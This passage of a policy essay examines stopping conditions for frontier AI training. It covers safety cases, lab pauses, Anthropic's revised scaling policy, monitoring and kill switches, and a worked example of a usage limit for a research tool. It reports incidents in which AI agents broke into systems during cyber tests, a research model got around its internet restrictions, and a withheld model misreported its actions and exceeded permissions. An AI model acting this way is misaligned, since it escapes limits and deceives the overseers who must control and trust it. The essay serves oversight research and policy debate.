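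A stopping condition for the cyber tests would probably have achieved little, because nobody was monitoring them closely enough to know when it had been met. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic said in a later assessment that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a misconfigured task has no permitted solution, to see what the model does.

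### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

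On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deploying a system in a given context, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that companies should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. Justifying development matters here because the break-ins happened before release.

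Under an ordinary stopping condition, training continues until somebody observes a warning sign. If developers need a safety case, training stops unless they can explain why it is safe, which makes them at least somewhat more likely to consider a danger that nobody had thought to measure. This requirement is close to the viability standard, applied to one training run instead of a whole agenda.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines include manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It also reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of such recognition that would block further progress. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside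 the company.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the full plan would be far better than existing practice but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The plan requires written dissents and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. This is sensible because a company that counts only successful attempts will learn about a dangerous tendency too late.

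OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An engineer can test how a wing fails, but a larger model can gain new abilities and fail in new ways at the same time. The people who write the safety case will also usually want training to continue, so they may argue persuasively for the run whether or not it is safe.

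OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also says the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Astra was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done and exceeded its permissions more often.

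Here a test result did lead OpenAI to cancel a release. But the case doesn't show how the company would treat a model that was both dangerous and popular, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision fairly routine and said the model wouldn't have been good for users.

### Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause

Anthropic had a written stopping condition long before the incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. The original wording, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Other companies adopted similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,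 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three policies it compared.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review.

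According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credited the old policy with better safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A company can't easily apply a rule to pause above a certain level of danger if it is still unsure after testing whether a model has reached that level.

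Thezvi mainly criticised Anthropic for largely replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable itself. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The competitive argument deserves some weight because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, a company that stops alone does not make its rivals less dangerous. However, Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the pledge, people should not have relied much on the pledge.

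Even so, Anthropic did pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the pretraining (initial training on text) of its next frontier model from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was dissatisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

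This delay may well have been more useful than anything the old pledge achieved. But Anthropic alone decided when to stop and would decide when it was satisfied, so outsiders had no way to predict the pause or to object if it ended too soon.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, bases its case for caution partly on whether developers are willing or legally required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Amodei wanted a law that would block training or deployment when capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would closely resemble the pledge his company had weakened in February, but it would also bind competitors, which would remove the main reason for weakening the pledge.

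Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable one, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. With a fixed wait, nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. The wait starts when training ends, and an inspector can check that date. But a company could let the period pass without testing the model, so somebody also has to specify what it must test before the period ends.

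Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. OpenAI wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

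### The parts of a stopping condition

A usable stopping condition needs a trigger, a way to measure it, someone outside the project to decide whether the trigger has occurred, an action to take, and terms for restarting. Few of the rules above have all five.

The trigger should be something that people who disagree about AI risk could all recognise. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether it is acceptable. Its August rule for monitoring is much better. When the monitoring system alerts staff to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove there is danger before they stop.

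Someone must also check that the measuring equipment is running. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A company that counted blocked requests would have seen none from this group and could easily have mistaken that for good news.

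The part of a stopping condition most often missing is a decision-maker outside the project. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. US government guidance from October 2026 also leaves the decision to senior leaders, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Leaders are outside a particular research team, but they want the company to succeed, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the work should stop.

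In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Publishing a critical report puts pressure on a company, but it is a weaker check than the power to keep a training run switched off.

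The action has to work as well. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions on its training and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. The trigger and the measurement worked, so a drill would have been more useful than a better threshold.

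Afterwards OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. OpenAI may be sincere, but its terms depend on how confident it feels rather than on a test. Under the more specific US guidance, developers should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent.

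New failures can also be used to set conditions for restarting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

### A condition for an invented research tool

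Suppose a charity runs a research assistant for alignment researchers on its own servers. It worries, as Kees and Janus did, that capabilities researchers will use the tool. It could adopt the following condition before it opens the first account.

| Part | The charity's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 60 people on capabilities teams use the tool in a calendar month. |
| Measurement | The charity asks users what they work on, and an outside auditor checks a random sample. |
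| Decider | Three people with no financial or professional tie to the charity receive the auditor's figures directly. If they don't decide within a week, the charity must act as if use has passed the limit. |
| Action | Within two days the charity closes all capabilities accounts and stops accepting new users. If the next monthly count is also above 60, it switches the tool off. |
| Restart | The panel votes to reopen the tool once the auditor has explained the rise and the charity has shown that it can keep use below 30. Without a vote, the restrictions stay. |

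A limit of zero would be simpler, but people move between teams and some do both kinds of work, so the charity would probably break it in the first week. It can choose a number by estimating the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and the tool makes each user 10% faster. If 320 alignment researchers use it, alignment research speeds up by 3.2%. Sixty capabilities users would speed up capabilities research by 0.06%, which would bring dangerous AI forward by about one day over five years. Both kinds of research would speed up equally if 3,200 capabilities researchers used the tool, but by then the method would have spread far beyond the charity's control, so the limit has to be much lower.

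The estimate assumes that all capabilities researchers contribute equally to progress. If 600 people at one leading company set the pace for everyone else, and the 60 users all work there, the tool speeds up that company by 1%. Dangerous AI then arrives about 18 days early, even though the charity has never broken its rule. The charity could set a separate limit for each leading company, but a single capabilities researcher might still use the tool to discover something as important as chain-of-thought prompting.

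Users may also describe their work inaccurately. Suppose 400 people use the tool, and 40 say they work on capabilities. Another 40 work on capabilities but say they work on alignment, so the true total is 80. The auditor checks 36 of the 360 people who say they work on alignment and multiplies the number of false answers by ten. The estimated total exceeds 60 only if the auditor finds at least three. The chance of finding two or fewer is about 21%, in which case the tool stays open for another month. Checking 120 people would reduce this chance to less than 1%, but it would cost more than three times as much.

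Some cases would defeat even a careful auditor. A company can move a capabilities researcher to a team with "safety" in its name, or let its real safety team use the tool and pass on the results. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that people determined to get around a rule will always manage it, so rules need a culture in which staff care about their purpose. That seems right, but a charity can't create that culture at the companies whose staff use its tool. It can at least count as a capabilities user anyone whose work the auditor can't classify.

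The charity may also be tempted to change the rule. If 58 capabilities researchers use the tool in March and donors like its growth, a limit of 120 may start to look reasonable. Anthropic issued four more versions of its scaling policy between April and July 2026. Banning revisions would be a mistake because they can be improvements, but the charity could require the panel's consent for any higher limit and wait six months before applying it, so that nobody can raise the limit to avoid an imminent stop.

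The most serious failure would be for the monthly count to fall to zero while capabilities researchers use the method more than ever. This could happen if a company read the charity's description of the tool, built its own copy and told its staff to close their accounts. The charity could add evidence of a copy as another trigger, but switching off its own servers would then hurt mainly alignment researchers. To prevent this harm, it needs a condition that applies before publication, such as withholding the description if an outside programmer can rebuild the tool from it.
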